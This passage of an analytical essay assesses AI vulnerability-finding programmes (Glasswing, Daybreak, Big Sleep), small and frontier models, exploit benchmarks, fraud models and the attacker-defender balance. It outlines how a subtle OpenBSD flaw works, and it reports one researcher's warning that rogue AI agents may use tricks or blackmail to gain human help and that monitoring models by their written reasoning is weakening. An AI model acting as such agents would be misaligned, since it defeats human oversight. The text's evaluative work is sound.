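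Big Sleep also found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program, and stopped attackers who were trying to use it, according to Google's account in SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*. If that account is right, this one flaw is better evidence of prevented harm than a much longer list of flaws would be, because attackers were already interested in it.

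CodeMender writes patches using Google's Gemini Deep Think models together with programs that analyse and test code. It also rewrites older code to remove whole classes of error. According to SecurityBrief UK, human reviewers see a patch only after automatic checks indicate that it fixes the underlying problem, works as intended and follows the project's style. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that in about six months CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. The count is Google's own, but it covers finished repairs. It would be more informative alongside the number of patches that maintainers rejected.

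### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws, so that they can check their own software. Anthropic also uses the model to scan open-source projects. According to a trade-press article reposted on longform.social, the programme costs $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations.

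Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after the first month that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. These numbers come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders cannot check most of them because the partners do not want to reveal flaws before users have installed the patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says he thinks this secrecy is a big problem. He also found something "fishy" in the data, since so few of the reported flaws had patches.

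The open-source half of the programme is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November 2026 the count was as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
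| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 37,966 candidates should not count as flaws yet. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Six outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic engaged these firms, but they had to reproduce each failure themselves, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than the model's own assessment.

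Confirmation also means less than it seems to, because the 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because they affect code that nobody can normally reach. In November, for example, Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request, sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted five low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs among them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Three reports did not describe bugs at all, and another was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

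Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, which is close to the firms' 94%, but only 11% described a vulnerability by the project's standards. The model was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging their importance. curl has raised its standards this year and is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects might confirm a larger share of reports as vulnerabilities. But Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security-data company VulnCheck, found a similar pattern across the programme in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

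The number of patches is also in dispute. Anthropic's headline figure is 629, but Garrity later counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the company's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The same ledger lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so patches are hard to count. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat Garrity's count. On either figure, maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of the findings Anthropic reported to them.

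### Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 in response to Glasswing. Part of it, Codex Security, scans the code of paying customers and others who enrol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that in about three months Codex Security scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) in 30,000 codebases, and that more than 500,000 of its findings "have been automatically determined to be fixed". This is by far the largest number any programme claims, but probably the least informative, because software judged what was fixed and a finding is not the same as a confirmed vulnerability. The total may include trivial problems, or suspect code that somebody replaced for other reasons.

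Another part, Patch the Planet, addresses the weakness of a raw count. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review the findings of OpenAI's models before any maintainer sees them and help write the patches, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). In the first week they worked with 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts hundreds of bugs, 51 issues filed and 64 proposed code changes. Maintainers had already fixed 19 of the 51 issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. That 37% fix rate after about a week is much better than Glasswing's, but dozens of engineers had cleared their schedules to achieve it. Trail of Bits also runs the project with OpenAI, so its figures are not independent. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*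 notes that many findings are still confidential, which leaves little for independent reviewers to examine.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. OpenAI sets the price of that access, so the sum is a poor guide to what the programme costs to run.

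The counts from the various programmes measure different things, so the totals in this table are not a league table.

| Programme and date | Found | Patched | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 54 of 70 planted flaws, plus 18 real ones | 43 planted, 11 real | The contest's organisers |
| Big Sleep, 2025 | 20 | No matching count | Google, then the affected projects |
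| CodeMender, October 2025 | No matching count | 72 | The projects that took the fixes; Google counted them |
| Glasswing, open-source scans, November 2026 | 37,966 candidates, 6,009 confirmed | 629 (217 in the ledger) | Outside firms confirmed the flaws; Anthropic counted the patches |
| Daybreak, Codex Security, June 2026 | No matching count | Over 500,000 "findings" | OpenAI's software |
| Daybreak, Patch the Planet, first week, June 2026 | 51 issues filed | 19 | Trail of Bits engineers, then maintainers |

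### Where the chain is slowest

Glasswing has backlogs in both human review and patching. Outside firms had examined only 17% of the candidate flaws by November, and the number of reported flaws awaiting patches has grown. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, which left 1,499 open. By 2 November, 4,458 were open, even though Anthropic had removed many duplicates from its total.

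Maintainers patched 532 of the reported flaws between those dates, a little over three a day. At that pace, patching the 4,458 would take nearly four years. This is a crude estimate, because some of the reports are false alarms and others had only just arrived. But maintainers would have to patch several times faster just to keep up with new reports, which came in at about 21 a day.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla dealt with its 271 flaws while it was still testing Mythos Preview. This is probably because, as Anthropic says, open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who did not choose the timetable. In a company, the people who ask for the scan can also tell programmers to deal with the results. AI seems able to speed up repair much more when the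 same organisation finds and fixes the flaws than when the finder has to wait for others to fix them.

Many of these queues have only one person to work through them. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. One volunteer at a university maintains the time zone file that many operating systems use. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. It also reports that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the project's private security mailing list had become nearly impossible to manage. Many people were running the same AI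 tools on the code, so they kept sending in flaws that others had already reported.

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly complained about worthless reports. Since the spring they have also received large numbers of good ones, a harder problem because filtering out bad reports does not help. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from it but said it was too early to tell. In October curl prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release date forward.

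When Anthropic sends reports to maintainers without outside review, it shifts the backlog from itself to them. Maintainers can ask for the unreviewed reports, as curl's did, and they know their code better than an outside firm does. But Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found the AI-written reports far too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but most of the fixes took human work.

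Money could shorten both queues if it pays for people. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, cites $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies to help maintainers sort reports and repair flaws. IBM and Red Hat have announced Project Lightwell, a far larger effort with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, to find flaws in open-source software and supply tested patches. In July, the American government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to set up a national clearing house for vulnerabilities. It is too soon to judge these commitments by the number of flaws repaired.

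### Old systems, banks and the last step

None of the counts above shows whether users have installed the patches. Anthropic notes that its "patched" figure does not mean the patches are widely installed. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells help with patching, so his estimate may be high.

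Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a day, the maintainers take two weeks to patch it, and a large company takes 40 days to install the patch. (Two weeks is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and it probably covers only those already patched.) The process takes 55 days. Finding the flaw instantly would reduce this to 54 days, while halving the installation time would reduce it to 35.

Old systems can be even harder to patch. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code on its Windows computers. The company asked the curl project to update the file, but the project could not, because another application had installed it and only that application's developers knew how to replace it without making the application crash. The flaws in that copy were public and patched versions of curl were available, but the company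 first had to work out which of its programs used the file.

Banks have a related problem because a faulty update can stop customers from paying. If a patch has a 2% chance of causing a £5 million outage, installing it untested has an expected cost of £100,000. Ten days of testing would remove that risk while the flaw stays open. If the flaw carries a 0.1% chance each day of a £20 million break-in, waiting costs £200,000 on average and the bank should install the patch at once. If the daily chance is 0.01%, waiting costs £20,000 on average and testing is better. The bank needs a good estimate of that daily chance for every patch, and severity ratings that are too high will lead it to rush patches that could have waited.

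The number of patches is rising. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expects its monthly totals to keep rising. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in a briefing quoted in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) that security teams "will likely be overwhelmed". A large bank can hire more testers, but a community bank with two technical staff depends on its suppliers. Subsidised access to a model that finds more flaws would not give those staff more time to install patches.

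More discoveries can therefore leave users no safer, or less safe for a time if reviewers spend time on trivial flaws while a dangerous one goes unreviewed. It is also unclear how many of the new discoveries would ever have mattered. On the Open Source Security podcast (2026), Garrity discussed figures for the first half of 2026 showing that published vulnerabilities were well up on the year before, but the number that attackers had used was not growing. Attackers may be slower than defenders to use AI, or most of the newly found flaws may be of little use to them. In either case, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety.

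The strongest argument for finding flaws faster is that developers can catch them before release. When programmers fix a flaw on the day they write it, nobody else has to report it, volunteer to fix it or install a patch. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure in the long run, and the speed at which companies already repair their own code partly supports this prediction. Catching flaws before release doesn't fix the copies of old code already in use.

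### Detecting intruders and sorting alerts

Some attackers will get in through flaws that nobody has repaired, or with a password that an employee gave away. Intrusion detection looks for them in the records that computers keep of logins, new programs and connections to other machines. Some detectors match these records against traces of past attacks. Others, often specialised models, learn how each machine normally behaves and raise an alert when it does something unusual. An accountant's computer would trigger an alert if it copied thousands of files at two in the morning, although the cause might be a new backup program.

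Analysts then have to sort the alerts, which is called triage. For each alert, they collect related records, work out what happened, and either close the case or investigate further. As in fraud detection, most alerts are false because real cases are rare. If a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes, triage requires about 21 full-time analysts. Few companies have that many, so their analysts skim or skip many alerts.

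A language model can collect the records related to a security alert, write a summary and recommend whether to close the case. This application is specialised but needs wide knowledge, because the evidence may include emails, program code and the habits of a particular office. If the model cuts the time spent on each alert from ten minutes to five, the same analysts can review twice as many. But they may start to accept its recommendations without checking them. If they do, a model that wrongly dismisses one real intrusion in twenty would make the company less safe, unless tired analysts were already missing more than that.

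A fair test would give the same alerts to analysts of similar experience, let half of them use the model, and count missed intrusions as well as time saved. Individual successes are much weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that at one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The case is encouraging because such fraud is hard to catch from payment records alone. But the bank's staff might have stopped the transfer anyway, and Anthropic's account does not include how many legitimate transfers the model flagged.

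## Whether security work needs the most capable general models

The government with a year of computing time faces a hard choice only if better protection depends on more capable general models. If small or specialised models can do the work, it could leave building frontier models to others and lose little security. The best evidence that defenders need frontier models is Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. Several companies have since tested cheaper models on the software flaws it became famous for finding, with conflicting results.

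### How Mythos Preview learned to find flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute its skill at this to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Their account is consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes training on internet text, other public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by further training to make the model a well-behaved assistant.

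The searches were simple. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run tests. They gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

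Security skill rose sharply from one general model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from a short description, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, also judged Mythos Preview a step up from earlier frontier models.

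If Anthropic's account is right, a laboratory that wanted a model much better at finding flaws had to build one much better at programming. This is plausible, because finding flaws mostly requires understanding code. But outsiders cannot check the account, and the training data of a model "not explicitly trained" for this skill may still have included a lot of security material. The internet is full of vulnerability reports, patches and hacking tutorials, so a model that learns to program from it also learns about security. Even if the account is right, general training may not be the most efficient way to acquire the skill. Testing this would require training a model mainly on security data with the same computing power and comparing the two.

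### Small models and the same flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that small, cheap models can already do much of the same analysis. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he founded AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. But he published the full transcripts, so others can inspect them.

Fort tested eight models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He gave them only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained each flaw. He added some context, such as that the data came from the network. Each model answered in a single reply, without using tools or running the code.

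All eight models found the first flaw, which is in the FreeBSD operating system. The code makes a classic error: it copies up to 400 bytes of network data into a space that holds only 96. The smallest model to find it uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

The second flaw, in OpenBSD, is much subtler. The system keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other computer has acknowledged. An attacker could crash the machine with a message that deletes the only entry in the list and then makes the program add a new entry after the deleted one. To do both, the message's starting number must be low enough to delete the old entry and high enough to create a new one. That should be impossible, but the numbers wrap round when they get too large, like the mileage counter on an old car, and the program never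 checks that the starting number is in a sensible range. A number about two billion away from that range passes both tests.

Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, fully explained this flaw, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort had also hinted that the models should consider what happens when the numbers wrap round, which is the hardest part of the problem.

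The models were much worse at recognising safe code. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers still reported a vulnerability. GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times. Another of Fort's tests used a few lines of Java that look vulnerable but are not. GPT-OSS-120b failed it, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed. Fort concludes that no single model is best across security tasks.

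### Why it helps to be handed the code

Anyone who receives a suspicious function already knows where to look. If a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model spots all five but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 505 reports, of which 1% are right. At ten minutes each, a reviewer needs 84 hours to check them all. The assumed 5% is much lower than the two-thirds in Fort's test because a freshly repaired function is unusually hard to judge, as it looks almost exactly like the flawed one.

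Fort replies that nobody should send the raw reports to a human. A well-designed system narrows the search first and tests each report afterwards, as Anthropic's does. For memory errors the test can be nearly perfect, because a diagnostic program detects the error when the code runs. Carlini and colleagues say all 112 Firefox bugs they reported with Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, were real. With a check like this, a cheap model that raises many false alarms could still be useful if it also flags the real flaws.

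AISLE's record supports part of Fort's argument. He credits it with finding over 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in a single OpenSSL release. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record is good evidence that the surrounding system is valuable but weaker evidence that small models are enough.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five publicly available models the whole file containing each flaw and let each model try eight times per flaw. None of the 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file fully explained the flaw, and the best one identified two of its three parts. No attempt fully explained the FreeBSD flaw either, although two by GPT-5.4 found the right function and part of the mechanism.

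The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD mechanism in all eight attempts, and Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once. Semgrep also found that filtering the code with conventional analysis before asking a model worked better than giving the model whole files. This approach is close to Fort's own recommendation.

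Vidoc Security, another security firm, got better results from some of the same models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 a file. Since Semgrep and Vidoc both used Opus 4.6, differences in instructions and tools probably explain much of the gap between their results.

None of the three companies ran Mythos Preview in these tests. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs across many files and cost nearly $20,000, so eight failures by a cheaper model don't show that it would fail with the same budget. Everyone who tested the cheaper models also knew the flaw was there.

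### Missing permission checks

A later benchmark covers a different kind of flaw, in which a program doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see what they request. For example, a customer might be able to read somebody else's invoice by changing the invoice number in a web address. Nothing crashes, so no diagnostic program can confirm the mistake, and a model has to work out who should be allowed to see what.

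Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) uses four codebases in which human reviewers confirmed 144 such flaws. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Access | Known flaws found | Reports that were right | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 24.4% | 76.3% | Not given |
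| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | Closed | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws and came fifteenth of 17 configurations. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored Mythos's reports by a different method. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that one model is best at everything.

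The software around the model mattered even more. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses (the instructions, tools and filters around a model), and the best found 6.5 times as many flaws as the worst. With a custom harness, the share of flaws found reached 72.2%. Semgrep sells such a harness and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conflicting results for Opus 4.6 are consistent with it. Building harnesses is specialised research, and it may improve detection of this kind of flaw more than a year of general progress would. The model still matters, since without a custom harness Claude Opus 5 found more than twice as many flaws as GLM 5.2.

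### Turning a flaw into an attack

The frontier model's lead is clearest in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a university-led benchmark of 41 repaired flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in the engine for 21 of them. No other model did so with the same harness, though one did for two flaws with a private harness. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times in two-hour attempts, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Claude models in both cases, but the makers of ExploitBench verified the results.

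Defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and maintainers badly need that proof because Claude tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. But a programmer can repair a missing length check without knowing how to exploit it. Fort seems right that defenders need to find, sort and patch flaws much more often than they need to build complete attacks. Frontier models therefore have their largest measured lead in building exploits, the skill that matters least to ordinary defence.

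### Models trained on security data

The models above are all general-purpose, so a language model trained specifically for security is a more direct test of specialisation. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models from IBM Research with 4 to 20 billion parameters. According to the article, they matched or beat frontier models on a range of security benchmarks. On matching vulnerabilities and bug tickets to the underlying type of weakness, the largest CyberPal model came first and the smallest second.

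A model this small can run inside a bank's own network, so the bank doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. The task also suits a small model because it involves sorting short texts into known categories. A good score on it is weak evidence of an ability to find a new flaw in a million lines of code. AISLE is again an interested party, and it is reporting IBM's research at second hand.

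In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) show rapid gains by another specialised family, the "alias" models, on a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes these models. Cybench has become too easy to separate the best systems. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, a general model that it says had no explicit security training, ten times on each of 35 Cybench puzzles, and the model solved all of them every time.

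### Payments are a different problem

Fraud scoring favours specialised models much more clearly. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, built what it calls a foundation model for payments and trained it on tens of billions of transactions. It is broader than a model for one type of fraud but still specialised, since it was trained on payments.

Stripe's payments foundation model takes its design from language models. The Stack quotes Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, as saying it was not obvious that this would work. Payments come in sequences with regular patterns, as words do, but they have fewer distinct "tokens" and less grammar-like structure. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the model evaluates each payment together with recent activity involving the buyer, the card, the device and the merchant.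 Older detectors also use context, but through features that people design, whereas a foundation model can learn combinations that nobody specified in advance.

Stripe says the new model raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%. The company also calls this a 64% improvement, because 97 is 64% more than 59. If the figures are right, the share of these attacks that Stripe misses fell from 41% to 3%.

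This is a company's claim about its own product, and it concerns a favourable case. Criminals who test stolen cards make many similar payments in a short time, which gives a model many related payments to compare. A single purchase with one stolen card provides less evidence. The bank or merchant also needs to know how many legitimate payments the model flags at the same threshold. In an independent comparison, Project Hertha found a much smaller overall gain from using a transformer instead of decision trees.

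Better labels may also have helped. Card networks don't label card-testing transactions, so Stripe had to develop its own ways of labelling them before it built the foundation model. More general AI would not have provided those labelled records.

A general language model could also score payments, but it is poorly suited to checking every one. Suppose a payment and its context take 2,000 tokens and a frontier model costs $5 per million tokens. Each check then costs one cent, or about 0.75p. Britain loses 5.7p to card fraud per £100 spent, so the expected fraud on a £20 purchase is 1.1p. Even if the model stopped all of that fraud, the checks would cost two-thirds as much as they saved.

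A check would cost about 0.02 cents at the price of the smallest model in Fort's test, so cost alone does not rule out language models. Delay is a bigger obstacle, because a decision-tree model scores a payment in milliseconds, while a language model that reasons in words typically takes seconds. The bank also needs a calibrated probability to compare with its thresholds. It cannot work out from a written explanation of why a payment looks odd whether the chance of fraud is 1% or 5%, and for a £400 purchase that difference can determine whether it should block the card.

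The two kinds of model can work together. If a cheap detector scores every payment and passes 1% of them to a language model, the average cost of the language model per payment falls to a hundredth. The language model can then read invoices or email exchanges that the detector cannot use. This would help most with scams in which the victim makes the payment.

### Why the two problems differ

Payments all arrive in the same format, and a bank has millions of past payments with mostly correct labels. A fraud detection model outputs one number, which the bank needs immediately. Aguirre expects a narrow system to do well under these conditions. When criminals change their methods, the bank can retrain the model on the new cases without giving it broader knowledge of the world.

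Code has no such standard form. To understand the OpenBSD flaw, a reviewer had to know how computers acknowledge data, how the C language compares numbers and what happens when a program follows a link to a deleted entry. The next important flaw may be in a video player or a payroll system and depend on completely different facts. A model trained only on past vulnerabilities would learn the common patterns, such as missing length checks, but would struggle with code whose purpose it did not understand.

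Some security tasks are more like detecting payment fraud than open-ended programming. Checking a suspected memory error gives a clear yes or no, and a detector of unusual logins processes the same fields in every record. Cheaper software can do these jobs, leaving the rest to a general model.

### "Cybersecurity superintelligence"

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose a goal between the two research programmes. They define cybersecurity superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best people in nearly all branches of security work, across all industries and against opponents who adapt. Such a system would be very broad, since computer security ranges from cryptography to protecting factory control systems, but it would not be ASI, because it could be useless outside security.

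One paper describes three stages of progress. PentestGPT, from 2023, advised people testing a network for weaknesses, but they typed the commands themselves. CAI, from 2025, let AI agents do the testing. The newest system, G-CTR, adds game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent. People would increasingly supervise the work rather than carry it out.

G-CTR uses a language model to turn the records of a test into a map of the steps an attacker could take. A conventional algorithm then calculates the best strategy for each side, assuming the other side also plays well. In one example, the defender should put 67% of its monitoring on one point in the network and 33% on another, which leaves the attacker a 3.5% chance of success. The system summarises the result in plain language and adds it to the AI agent's instructions.

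In 44 trial attacks on practice networks, this guidance raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%, a large gain given that the language model itself was unchanged. But with only 44 trials, each percentage depends on a small number of successes, and the guided agents still failed more than half the time. The trials also compared guided agents with unguided AI, so they do not support the paper's claim that these systems reason better than people.

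The paper's claims about speed also need care. It says CAI works 3,600 times faster than people on specific tasks and 11 times faster overall, across 54 challenges. Challenges rated "very easy" account for two-thirds of the human time in that total. People supposedly spent nearly ten days on them, which may include time when they were asleep or doing other work. Without those challenges, CAI is about four times faster overall, and on the two hardest levels people were faster than CAI.

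Help Net Security's *Waiting for AI superintelligence?* says it is uncertain whether current systems are heading towards superintelligence, and stresses that people must still set the objectives and limits. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues agree that human supervision is needed, but admit that human intuition may not be enough to supervise faster systems with better strategies. Specialisation would therefore not remove the problem of control. It would also still depend on general AI, because the strategic calculations guide a language model that does the work.

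### Which jobs depend on frontier progress

Scoring payments for fraud does not depend on frontier models. Fraud teams have borrowed ideas from general AI research, including the transformer, but they can develop these with their own data. Detecting unusual network activity and sorting reports into known categories probably do not depend on frontier models either.

Finding common flaws no longer requires the most capable general models, provided that a good system selects the code to examine and checks the results. Many repairs do not seem to require them either, since the entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge patched most of the planted flaws with language models available in 2025.

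Finding subtle flaws in large programs depends more on progress in frontier models, and developing complete exploits depends on it most. Better general models could also rate the severity of flaws more accurately and write patches that maintainers can accept without rework. These improvements would probably help defenders more than finding additional flaws, since Project Glasswing already finds far more than maintainers can repair.

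Security work can still depend on general AI research even if it does not need the most capable models. The small models in Fort's test exist because laboratories spent years building larger ones. AISI found that one open-weight model performed roughly as well in its cyber tests as a closed model released five months earlier. If general research had stopped in 2023, defenders would not have most of these tools. If it stopped now, they would keep the tools they have and could improve the harnesses, but they might wait much longer for a cheap model that finds flaws like the one in OpenBSD.

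These tests do not show how much they would lose. The most useful comparison would give Mythos Preview and several cheaper models the same unfamiliar codebases, harness and budget, then count confirmed flaws, false alarms and accepted patches. Another would give general training and security training equal computing power, to test whether Mythos Preview's route was necessary. For fraud, decision trees, a payments foundation model and a general language model should score the same real payments, each flagging the same share of honest customers, with the delay and cost of each recorded. Stripe compared its new model with its own earlier ones, and Hertha used simulated crime, so neither result shows how much fraud a bank would stop by switching.

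## How faster general AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders

A better general model helps both the defenders who repair software and the attackers who break into it. It could still make computers safer if defenders get it first and fix the flaws it finds before attackers catch up.

### Pachocki's argument

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls defence against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and he expects AI agents to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Some people will train agents to do harm, and he thinks such an agent is likely to go further than its operator intended. Other agents may pursue their own objectives and use bargains, tricks or blackmail to get people to help them.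 He also worries about new technologies that AI might make possible, such as engineered pathogens.

He concludes that defenders will need AI that is both powerful and aligned, meaning it tries to do the right thing by human standards. They would use it to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. Of these jobs, stopping rogue agents probably most needs a frontier model. A maintainer can spend two weeks on a patch, but an agent that crosses a network in minutes leaves no time for human review. A weaker model might also fail to recognise what a stronger one is doing.

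Pachocki writes, however, that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd given the stakes. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and its tests indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards for further development. Until those standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

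OpenAI sells frontier models, so its chief scientist has an interest in concluding that defenders need them. The limits he acknowledges are more persuasive because they go against that interest. His most urgent recommendation is to use the best models already available to tighten the security of critical systems during what he sees as a narrow window. That is a reason to deploy current models quickly, but the case for training new ones depends on what attackers will have next year.

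### Whether frontier research creates the threat

One objection is that frontier laboratories create much of the danger they offer to defend against. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview learned to build exploits through general training that was not aimed at security. If a laboratory responds to the threat from such a model by training a better one, it also creates the next threat, and the same argument then justifies training another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern about defensive AI in general, since tools that detect vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find them.

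Supporters of frontier research answer that rivals would build these models anyway, and the events of April 2026 support this. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed that month some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen since it began testing. If Anthropic had stopped work in March, attackers and defenders would still have faced a similar model within weeks.

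This answer shows that one laboratory achieves little by stopping alone, but not that all of them should continue. Each can cite the others as a reason to continue, so they may all speed up even if each would prefer a slower pace. Pachocki seems to recognise this problem. He directs OpenAI's research towards AI that improves AI because he believes nothing else will keep the company at the frontier, but he does not claim that greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice.

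The followers also depend partly on the leaders. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 does much worse on cyber exploits than the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. If Kimi K3's developers did rely on distillation, part of the open-weight threat comes from the frontier models, and slower progress at the frontier would slow the followers too. It would not stop them, since they also have their own researchers and computing power.

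Both the reply and the counter-reply are therefore partly right. A laboratory that trains a stronger model makes the threat arrive a few weeks sooner if a rival is close behind, and much sooner if its rivals are copying it.

### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

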